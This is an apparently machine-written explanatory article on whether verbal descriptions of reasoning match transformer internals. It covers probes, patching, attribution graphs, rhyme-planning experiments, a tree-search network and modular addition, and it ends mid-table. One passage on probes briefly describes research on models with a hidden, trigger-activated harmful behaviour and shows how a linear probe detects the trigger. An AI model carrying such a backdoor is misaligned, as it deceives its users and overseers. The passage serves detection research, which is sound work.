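# How far natural-language descriptions of reasoning steps match the internal computation of transformer models

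## How a transformer computes, how text is generated from it, and how descriptions are tested

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly every large language model, including those that run ChatGPT and Claude. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. Training also produces the procedures the network uses to add two numbers or complete a rhyme. Nobody writes these procedures down, and they are stored in the weights as billions of unlabelled numbers.

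People describe transformers as if they followed a series of named steps, such as carrying the one, planning the end of a line or checking their work. Such a description may be true of the computation inside the network, true only of the program that runs the network and assembles text from its predictions, or true of neither. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what happens when a transformer runs and how to check an English sentence against a computation on numbers. Most of the checks come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey its methods in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

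### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a transformer processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words that need not mean anything on their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The transformer then looks up each identifier's embedding, a long vector of numbers that it learned in training.

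From here on every token position has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) pictures these as parallel streams, one above each token of the input. The streams pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. Both read from the stream and add their result to it. If h stands for the streams as they enter a layer, the layer computes

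h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and hands h″ to the next layer. (A rescaling step, which this leaves out, changes little in the picture.) Because each part only adds, the vector at the top of the stack equals the embedding plus everything that every component wrote on the way up. Barez and colleagues treat this as central to the field, since it lets researchers split a prediction into contributions from separate components.

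A layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. At every position, each head computes three short vectors from the stream, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, which gives one score per position, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the values and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with "bank", whose embedding is the same in every text. At "bank", a head that puts its weight on "river", a few tokens earlier, adds information that indicates which meaning is intended. A mask blocks all later positions, so information only moves forward through the text. The weights a head assigns on a particular text make up its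 attention pattern.

The MLP multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

A forward pass is one run of this calculation, from the text so far to the probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one position during a forward pass. A learned mechanism is a computation that the trained weights carry out during a forward pass.

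### From probabilities to text

A forward pass produces a probability for each possible next token. A separate program, the decoding procedure, then selects one. It can always take the most probable token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text, runs the network on the longer text, and repeats. More elaborate decoding procedures, such as beam search, keep several unfinished continuations and compare them.

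The decoding procedure is ordinary code, so anyone who has the code can see what it does. If a system compares five endings for a sentence because the program keeps five, that comparison comes from the program and would still happen with a different network.

Within a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and only forward along the text. A result that first appears at layer 30 can be used at layer 31, at the same position or a later one, but not at layer 5 of any position. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can build on one another, and this limit is the same for easy and hard questions. Suppose a text lists a hundred rules of the form "from A go to F", in shuffled order, and asks where forty moves from A will lead. Each move needs the result of the one before. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research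 on multi-step reasoning, collects proofs that, under standard assumptions about complexity classes, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve inherently serial problems once they grow long enough.

Writing tokens removes this cap on serial steps. When the decoding procedure adds "F" to the text, the next forward pass takes F, a result from the top layer, as an input at the bottom layer. The network can then use all its layers again to work out the next move. Halverson calls these serial steps on demand. Pan and colleagues explain in theoretical terms that the effective depth of the computation grows with the length of the generated text, which extends what a transformer can compute to every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Developers now train models to write long stretches of such text, usually called a chain of thought, before they answer.

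None of this requires the written words to describe the computation. In their survey, Pan and colleagues report an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which models solved complex reasoning tasks after generating only filler, such as rows of dots. Pan and colleagues attribute the gain to extra depth. That seems doubtful, because a dot is the same whatever the network has worked out, so it carries no result back to the first layer. The dots more likely provide room for parallel work. Under either explanation, nobody could have recovered the steps from the text.

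### Where descriptions come from

A researcher may propose a description as a hypothesis, for instance that a network adds numbers column by column. The researcher can say in advance what evidence would count against it.

A model can also generate a description of its own work, as a chain of thought before the answer or as an explanation afterwards. It produces this text in the same loop as all its other text, one probable token at a time, and no part of the loop copies an activation into words. A model trained on thousands of schoolbook explanations can correctly explain long addition even if its own computation does not use that method. A fluent description is a confabulation when its content does not come from the process it is supposed to describe. Some researchers suppose that a suitably prompted model can report internal variables that an outside observer could not reliably infer from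 its behaviour. Barez and colleagues call this the privileged access hypothesis and count it among the field's working assumptions that nobody has rigorously proved.

Some tools take an activation as input and produce English. The tool is typically a second language model, which its developers have trained on activations paired with questions and answers about what those activations contain. Its output can be a guess. Barez and colleagues describe how the tool may reconstruct from the activation the text that the first model was processing, and then infer a likely explanation from that text, as any reader could. They cite two studies from 2026 that found such failures severe and widespread in existing tools.

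### What a network computes, and how

The vision scientist David Marr held that fully understanding an information-processing system requires analysis at three levels, which Keller and Eisenmann set out for language models. The computational level concerns which problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level concerns the procedure and how the system represents the problem, and the implementational level concerns the physical substrate. For a network that adds, "it returns the sum of two numbers" is a computational description. "It adds the units, carries the one and adds the tens" and "it looks up the answer in a table" are both algorithmic descriptions. The two procedures return the same sums, so people who agree that a network adds may still mean different things.

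Language models are an odd case for this scheme. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers understand the hardware and the matrix multiplications that run on it very well. The procedure that billions of trained weights implement through those multiplications remains obscure.

A description can also be right about what problem a system solves but wrong about how the system solves it. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), which concerns symbolic theories of human thought, argues that a symbolic account may remain useful for stating the problem even if the underlying process is not symbolic. With language models, a person may see correct sums and conclude, without enough evidence, that the model used the method taught in school.

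Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that does not match how the model reached that prediction.

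Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. People who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

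Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so the two will differ on some inputs. They expect that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and they ask instead how faithful an explanation is, on which tasks and for which inputs. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats testing faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers rely on proxies whose results can vary across tasks and models. It attributes this to the model's decision process not being directly observable. That is only partly true of a transformer whose weights are available. Researchers can record every activation exactly, but they cannot directly observe which steps of a described procedure those activations correspond to.

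### Five tests of a description

Suppose a small network receives three whole numbers and returns their sum, and its computation is described as "it adds the first two, then adds the third to the result". Five kinds of evidence can help test this description, listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. The description predicts outputs. For 2, 3 and 4 it predicts 9, and the network returns 9.
2. A probe can read the described quantities. A simple model, trained on activations from a middle layer, recovers the 5 that the first two numbers make.
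3. Patching those quantities changes the output as predicted. A researcher replaces the activation that holds 5 with its counterpart from a run on 4, 5 and 1, where it holds 9, and the network now returns 13.
4. The steps follow from the weights. Working through the matrices, the researcher shows that an early layer adds the first two inputs and a later layer adds the third.
5. Rival descriptions fail. If the network added the last two numbers first, some activation would hold 7, and replacing it with the 6 from the other run would give 8. No activation behaves that way.

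Correct outputs are poor evidence of which method a model used, since every sound method of adding two numbers gives the same sum. Outputs are more informative on inputs where different methods would make different mistakes.

A probe is usually linear: it multiplies an activation by a matrix, adds a constant, and returns an estimate of the quantity. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that any later layer uses it. The probe may even have computed the quantity itself. In the toy case, a linear probe could get the sum from an activation that holds 2 and 3 separately, because it can add. As a safeguard, Barez and colleagues, following Hewitt and Liang, suggest training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. High accuracy on both is weak evidence about what the activation contains. For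 some purposes, it is enough that the information is present. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger in the prompt (the text given to the model) switches on. A linear probe separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, so it makes a good alarm even if the network never uses the direction that the probe reads.

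Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Its rungs are associations, interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. They give the example of a model refusing harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim an effect under the tested conditions, but not that the site is *the* refusal mechanism.

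Patching, also called interchange intervention, is a strong test because its prediction is specific. In the toy network, the output should become 13, not just something other than 9. Patching can still mislead. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that patching part of an activation can change the output through a parallel pathway that is normally inactive, so that the researcher credits the wrong part. The paper also controls for patches whose effect does not depend on the information they are supposed to carry. In the toy network, one such control would patch in the activation from a run on 1, 4 and 8, where the first two numbers again add up to 5. If the output changes anyway, the patch carried something besides the sum. Causal abstraction is a formal theory of what a whole set of such swaps must show before a description counts as matching a network.

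Ablation is a blunter intervention, in which researchers remove or block a component, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measure what the model loses. If the model then gets sums wrong, the component was necessary for them, but the experiment doesn't show what it contributed. Researchers can also block everything else and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They often apply both methods to a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they propose as the mechanism. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. Null results are also hard to interpret, because a component may appear unused when another does the same job.

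Deriving the steps from the weights ranks higher because it can cover inputs that nobody has tried, but so far it has worked mainly in small networks. In a well-known case that Barez and colleagues retell, Elhage and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer with attention and no MLPs. Given the sequence A B C A B, the network predicts C. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the stream at C also records that B came before it. A head in the second layer matches the latest B against that record, attends to C and raises its probability. Researchers call this second head an induction head.

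Several different descriptions of the same computation may all pass causal tests. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), trained MLPs on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every explanation that met their criteria. They found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters also contain multiple circuits for the same behaviour, but that these circuits are interchangeable in function. Researchers who disagree about where a computation happens may therefore still agree about what is computed.

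Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for the set of explanations that the available experiments cannot tell apart. They compare these explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up will not distinguish them, but a magnet will. Researchers can therefore rule out only the rival explanations they have thought of, and only with the interventions they have tried.

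### Attribution graphs

All five tests need a description to test, and in a large model it can be hard to guess one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic developed a method for generating candidates. They train a substitute for the model's MLPs that is built from features, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to a recognisable concept. For a single prompt, they then draw an attribution graph, a diagram whose arrows show which features influenced other features and the output. Each arrow's weight is the source feature's activity times the strength of its connection to the target. The full graph is too large to read, so they prune it, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

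One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group. Each runs through features that promote the word's first letter and ends at features that promote "DAG".

The method's main weakness is that the graph describes the substitute, not the model. Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest substitute for an 18-layer model matched the original's most likely token on only half of the test prompts. To study a given prompt, they add correction terms that make up the difference and fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. This guarantees that the outputs match exactly, but the researchers acknowledge that the substitute may reach them by a different mechanism.

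Holding attention fixed also limits what the graph can explain. In the paper's example, the model continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this output back to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model located the token that had followed the earlier "Aunt". Induction heads do this through their attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

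An attribution graph is a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They suppressed or boosted groups of features and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph implied. Ameisen and colleagues found that such predictions hold reasonably well for effects a few layers above the intervention, but much worse for effects many layers above it. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published case studies from among these successes.

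## Rhyming verse: search run by the decoding program and planning learned in the weights

When a language model completes a couplet with a line that rhymes and makes sense, a natural explanation is that it compared several continuations and picked the best. The comparison could happen in three places, and the couplet can be the same in each case. The decoding procedure may keep several unfinished lines and compare their probabilities. The model may write several endings into its chain of thought and then choose one. Or the network may represent several endings in its activations during a forward pass, without any of them appearing in the text.

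### Beam search

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and never changes an earlier choice. Beam search keeps k unfinished texts at once, where k is the beam size. As the textbook chapter *Beam Search* explains, the program first keeps the k most probable tokens, each as the start of one candidate text. At every later step, it runs the network on each candidate, which gives k × V possible extensions for a vocabulary of V tokens, and keeps the k most probable. A candidate's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

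In an example with a beam size of 2 and two-word sentences, the network gives "Dogs" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "Birds" 0.4. After "Dogs", the most likely word is "bark", at only 0.4 because dogs do many things. After "Birds", the most likely word is "sing", at 0.9.

- Dogs bark: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20
- Birds sing: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

Greedy decoding commits to "Dogs" and ends with "Dogs bark". Beam search keeps both first words and returns "Birds sing", which has the higher product (0.36 against 0.20). The weights are identical in the two runs. During beam search, the network makes one forward pass over "Dogs" and another over "Birds", and neither pass has the other candidate among its inputs, so only the decoding program compares the two products.

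Beam search is a compromise between greedy decoding and exhaustive search. For a vocabulary of 10,000 and a text of ten tokens, greedy decoding evaluates 10⁵ options, while exhaustive search would compare all 10⁴⁰ possible texts.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "model", which can mean either the trained network or the whole system that produces text. A guide from TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, calls decoding strategies "critical components of the model". A system with beam search does consider several continuations and pick the best, but this is not evidence that the trained network does so itself.

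### Programs that use a model for single steps

Other programs search over larger pieces of text. In self-consistency, a method from 2022, the program has the model answer the same question many times, each time with a chain of thought whose tokens the program draws at random. The program, not the network, then counts the final answers and returns the most frequent one. If 14 of 20 attempts end in the same answer, that indicates how the network spreads its probabilities.

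Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, comes closer to what people mean by deliberation. A program stores partial solutions as nodes of a tree. It prompts the model to propose next steps, prompts it again to rate them, and expands the most promising ones. When the ratings are poor, the program can return to an earlier branch. The log of a run shows a real search with backtracking, but the program controls when to backtrack, using the model's proposals and ratings.

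*Verbalized Algorithms* (Lall, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) takes this division of labour furthest. The method starts with a classical algorithm that relies on a yes-or-no question, such as whether one item is larger than another. It keeps the algorithm's control flow and uses a language model only to answer that question, restricting the model's output to "yes" or "no".

Their simplest task is to find the largest of up to 1,000 whole numbers. In one version, the program runs a knockout tournament. It pairs off the numbers, asks the model which of each pair is larger, and discards the losers. A thousand numbers take 10 rounds and 999 questions. Lall and colleagues tried this with three sizes of Qwen3, a family of Alibaba models whose weights anyone can download. The smallest model already struggled with 100 numbers when it was given the whole list and asked for the maximum. With 1,000 numbers,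 only the tournament was reliable. They also sorted customer reviews with a variant of the quicksort algorithm. A model with 4 billion parameters (weights) that compared reviews in pairs did better than one with 32 billion that gave each review a score.

So a system can carry out an algorithm that its network cannot carry out when given the whole problem at once. "It finds the maximum by a knockout tournament" is an exact description of such a system, and anyone can confirm it by reading the code. Lall and colleagues count this as an advantage because they understand the algorithm in full and can inspect each decision separately. The classical algorithm's guarantees also hold, provided the network's answers are right, but one wrong answer can eliminate the true maximum.

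The description does not cover how the network answers a single question. The network may compare the leading digits, or do something that works only for familiar numbers. The tournament doesn't imply that the answers are consistent, either. Lall and colleagues found it worthwhile to correct for the order in which the two numbers appear in the prompt, a correction that would change nothing if the network compared numbers perfectly. They ask each question both ways round. If the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for "Is X larger than Y?" and 0.3 for "Is Y larger than X?", they average 0.9 with 1 − 0.3 to get 0.8.

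### Candidates in the written text

A model can also compare candidate rhymes in its chain of thought. It may write that the line could end in "rabbit" or "habit" and that "rabbit" goes better with a carrot. Models trained to reason at length also write that an approach has failed and start another. Plain greedy decoding will produce such text without a special program. The written candidates can then influence what follows.

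Here the statement that the model considered two endings accurately describes the text, but the written comparison may not have determined the choice. The network may already have been on course to produce "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of the comparison.

### "Rabbit" before the line that ends in it

In a 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and took the most probable token at every step. The model continued directly with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", so any comparison of candidates could not have taken place in the decoding program or in the text.

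A network might write a rhyming line in two ways. It might improvise, composing the line without regard to its ending and choosing a word that fits both the sense and the rhyme only when the last word is due. Or it might plan, representing a possible last word first and composing the line towards it. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find improvisation.

In an attribution graph drawn backwards from the output "rabbit", some of the most important features are active at the newline, before the model has written any of the second line. According to the graph, features on the last token of the first line, "it", activate features for the rhyming sound. At the newline, these activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". Both sets of candidate features feed into features at the end of the second line that raise the probability of "rabbit".

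The researchers then suppressed the model's "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature they had found in a different poem. They did this at one token position at a time, and the last word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

They also had the model regenerate the whole line under such interventions, with 500 samples for each, and the words before the rhyme changed too. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes one line that the model produced with "rabbit" suppressed: "His hunger was a powerful habit". The line no longer contains the comparison with an animal or the word "like" that introduced it. In a separate attribution graph for "like", the "rabbit" features at the newline promote features that are active before comparisons. The change in the earlier words is the strongest part of the evidence, because an intervention on the rhyme should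 not change the words leading up to it if the network chooses the rhyme at the last moment.

A plan formed at the newline can persist across forward passes even though the decoding procedure passes on only the chosen token. Later tokens cannot alter the activations at the newline, so these are the same in every subsequent pass, and attention heads at later positions can read them.

Lindsey and colleagues tested how general the effect was by injecting "rabbit" or "green" into each of 25 randomly sampled poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. With "green" injected, it followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This line suits the scene but doesn't rhyme, so the injected word overrode the rhyme scheme. One line listed as a success ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents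 some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their tool may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

The experiments only partly support the description "considers several continuations and picks the best". Two candidates were active together before the line began, and changing them changed the line. But the candidates were single words, not finished continuations, and the experiments don't show a step in which the network compares "rabbit" with "habit" and selects the better one. "Represents possible rhyme words in advance and composes towards one" is closer to the evidence. In 2026, researchers repeated the experiment on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a tool that turns activations into English.

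### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the same model. Several groups have tried versions of it on open models, and their results vary with the model and with what each group counts as a plan.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for saying that a model plans. A representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and to produce earlier words that make the later word fit (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from the activations is not enough, because a network that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future outputs but needs no plan.

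In Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test, the model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", and the choice of "an" over "a" depends on a word the model has not yet written. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the smallest versions always chose "a". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the coming noun, performance on the "an" cases fell.

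Couplets gave a weaker result. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models then ended on the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. The attribution graphs suggest this is because the models retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line late, when features that indicate the approaching end of the second line direct attention back to it. This is closer to improvisation than to what happened in Claude. In a minority of couplets, though, the largest model had features for a specific word slightly earlier, such as "night" before "in the night".

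Maar and colleagues went further, concluding from tests on 23 open models, the smallest with 1 billion parameters, that implicit planning is universal. They averaged the activations for first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations at a single token. This shifted the rhyme in every model when applied at the last word of the first line, but at the newline it had a pronounced effect only in Google's Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

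The intervention on the last word does not by itself show that the model plans its rhyme. If the first line ends in "fright", a model without any plan can attend to "fright" only when a rhyme is due, and changing the activation there would still change the rhyme. The newline is more informative because it has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there has come from elsewhere in the text.

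Maar and colleagues have a second kind of evidence. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rhyme must have influenced the words before the gap. But this would also happen if that influence began only a few words before the end of the line. Part of the disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen is probably about how early the influence must begin to count as planning.

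In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions directly in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Linear probes could read the upcoming rhyme at the newline, most clearly in the largest models. They then patched in the newline activations from a line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching all layers changed the output to the new rhyme in 67 of 100 samples. In the other 13 models, it did so in at most 7, so most of the models held the rhyme at the newline but did not use it from there. The 100 samples came from only five pairs of prompts, which makes the exact rates uncertain, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the small number of prompts.

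Ma and Rui also found part of the mechanism in Gemma-3-27B. Up to about layer 30 of 62, patching the rhyme word changed the output. After that, its effect dropped sharply, and patching the newline changed the output instead. They traced the transfer to five attention heads, which accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect of patching the newline at the layer where that effect was largest.

An intervention at the newline can also have a large effect unrelated to planning. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) injected features for a new rhyme word at the newline in four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one set-up, the injected word appeared immediately after the newline in 703 of 720 lines, but the rhyme did not change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which opens with the injected word "around" and ends with the poem's original rhyme.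 Jacopin also replaced the entire newline activation of Gemma 2 2B at every layer. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention.

Jacopin reads this as limiting where the Claude result holds rather than refuting it, and that seems right. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a few Gemma models use information at the newline to determine a rhyme several words later. Many other models rhyme without doing so, so the claim that "language models plan their rhymes" is too broad.

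### Backward chaining in a tree

The rhyme experiments locate a plan but do not explain every step that produces it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) traces a search almost layer by layer in a much smaller network.

A transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters learned to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's connections, called edges, as pairs of parent and child, then names a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node without children. The network must output the path from root to goal, one node at a time. With greedy decoding, it produced the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 trees not seen in training.

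The first move is the hard one because the network must work out which branch contains the goal within one forward pass, without writing intermediate steps. Starting from the goal is easier, since every node has only one parent. Suppose the edges include R→A, R→B, B→D and D→G, the root is R and the goal is G.

1. In layer 1, the attention head copies each parent to the position of its child. The position of G in the edge D→G now holds both D and G. The head also copies the goal, G, to the last position in the prompt, where the network will make its prediction.
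2. In layer 2, the head at the last position looks for the edge that leads to G and copies its parent, D.
3. In layer 3, the head looks for the edge that leads to D and copies B.
4. In layer 4, it looks for the edge that leads to B and copies R. The chain has reached the root, and the node just below the root is B, which is the correct next move.

Brinkmann and colleagues use the term "deduction heads" for the heads that do this. These resemble induction heads but retrieve the token before the earlier copy, not the one after it. The researchers call the whole procedure backward chaining, a term from symbolic AI for reasoning from a goal back to what is already given. Layer 1 prepares the edges, which leaves five layers for climbing, so the chain can cover at most five edges.

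Probes supported the account of layer 1. A linear probe could barely recover an edge from the child node's position before that layer, but recovered it perfectly afterwards. For the climbing steps, Brinkmann and colleagues used a stricter causal test called causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place, even if the trees otherwise differ. They swapped each head's outputs in this way, and the network kept close to 100 per cent of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

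On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still behaved as described, but the heads in the last two layers, 5 and 6, failed the same test. Swapping their outputs made the network give wrong answers with high confidence. Brinkmann and colleagues state that these two heads are not accurately described as deduction heads across all inputs.

They found two other mechanisms that help with long paths. One uses "register tokens", which are positions, such as commas, that carry no information the network still needs. While the last position climbs from the goal, these positions climb from other nodes in the tree, and later layers join the pieces. If the last position holds the stretch from B to the goal and a comma holds the stretch from A to B, the network can get from A to the goal without climbing every edge in sequence. Patching the register tokens after layer 4 had no effect when the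 goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a clear effect beyond that.

The other mechanism is a guess that favours branches that continue, whether or not the goal lies on them. The heads in layers 5 and 6 attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent. This lowers the scores of leaves elsewhere in the tree, while for most other nodes the two effects roughly cancel. The scores of the current node's children are not lowered, because the heads skip the edges that lead to them, and they rise for any child that has children of its own. The guess is often right in trees with long paths, because they have fewer forks.

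"Backward chaining" is thus a good name for what the network does up to five edges from the goal. In symbolic AI, however, the term refers to a loop that applies one rule as often as the problem requires. The network has instead learned the climbing step separately in each of several layers, and after the last of these layers it combines stored pieces with a rule of thumb. Someone who took the name literally would wrongly expect it to handle a path of ten edges in the same way as a path of three. The analysis also covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the training prompts listed them in random order.

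The same description can instead be true of the text a model writes. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn this tree task if it can write out its steps. It writes the path from the goal to the root, one node per forward pass, then writes that path in reverse. This network also works backwards from the goal, but each step appears in its output, and the length of the chain does not depend on the number of layers.

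### Telling the cases apart

The easiest way to rule out search by the decoding program is to make it keep only one text and always take the most probable token. Any comparison of alternatives must then happen in the network or in the written text. This check requires access to the code or at least to its settings. A user of a commercial product usually has neither, and can't tell from a good answer whether the product generated one attempt or fifty.

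If the model has written out its candidate rhymes, a researcher can edit them and let it continue. If the researcher changes the model's written choice from "rabbit" to "habit" and the model still ends the line with "rabbit", the written choice did not determine the ending.

To test for a mechanism in the weights, the researcher changes an activation inside a forward pass and leaves the decoding program and the text unchanged. The position of the change matters because a change just before the output may influence only the next token, and a change at the original rhyme word may alter the rhyme even if the model has no plan.

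One system may need all of these checks. Lall and colleagues also ran their number tournament with models that write a chain of thought before each answer, which made it almost ten times slower and helped little. In that version, the code runs the tournament, and the network writes the text, which may include a comparison of two numbers. Reading the code is enough to confirm how the tournament runs. Editing the text would show whether the written comparison affects the answer. Neither would show how the network computes that 7,212 is larger than 7,198. To learn that, a researcher would have to find the activations that represent the digits, replace them with those of another number, and see whether the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

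## Modular addition: a described algorithm confirmed in the weights

In modular addition, the count starts again after a fixed number, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 plus 5 gives 3. Addition modulo 113 uses the numbers 0 to 112, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task and worked out its method from the weights. The result is probably the best-supported match between a procedure described in words and what a trained network computes.

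According to Nanda and colleagues, their network ends up adding numbers modulo 113 by turning each number into angles and adding the angles, instead of memorising all 12,769 sums, which a network could also do. A person would add 100 and 50, notice that 150 is too large, and subtract 113.

### The procedure

For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The procedure has four steps.

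1. Map a to the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and b to cos(wb), sin(wb). Each pair is a point on a circle, and raising the number by one turns the point by k/113 of a full circle.
2. Combine the pairs with the angle-addition identities:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Score every candidate answer c with a third identity:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
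4. Repeat this for a few frequencies, add up the scores, and output the candidate with the highest total.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the third step as winding the clock back by c. If c is the right answer, this returns the point to zero, where the cosine has its maximum value of 1.

For example, on a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 5 is at 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.5 × (−0.87) − (−0.87) × 0.5 = 0 and a sine of (−0.87) × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, up to rounding, which is the point at 90°. The score for candidate c is therefore 0 × cos(30°c) + 1 × sin(30°c). This is 0.87 for 2 and 4, −1 for 9, and highest for 3, at 1, so the answer is 3.

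With 113 numbers and only one circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At k = 14, eight steps turn the point by 112/113 of a circle, almost back to where it began, so a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed most closely uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows some scores for 100 + 50 when all five count equally. This is a simplification, because the trained network weights them differently.

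| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
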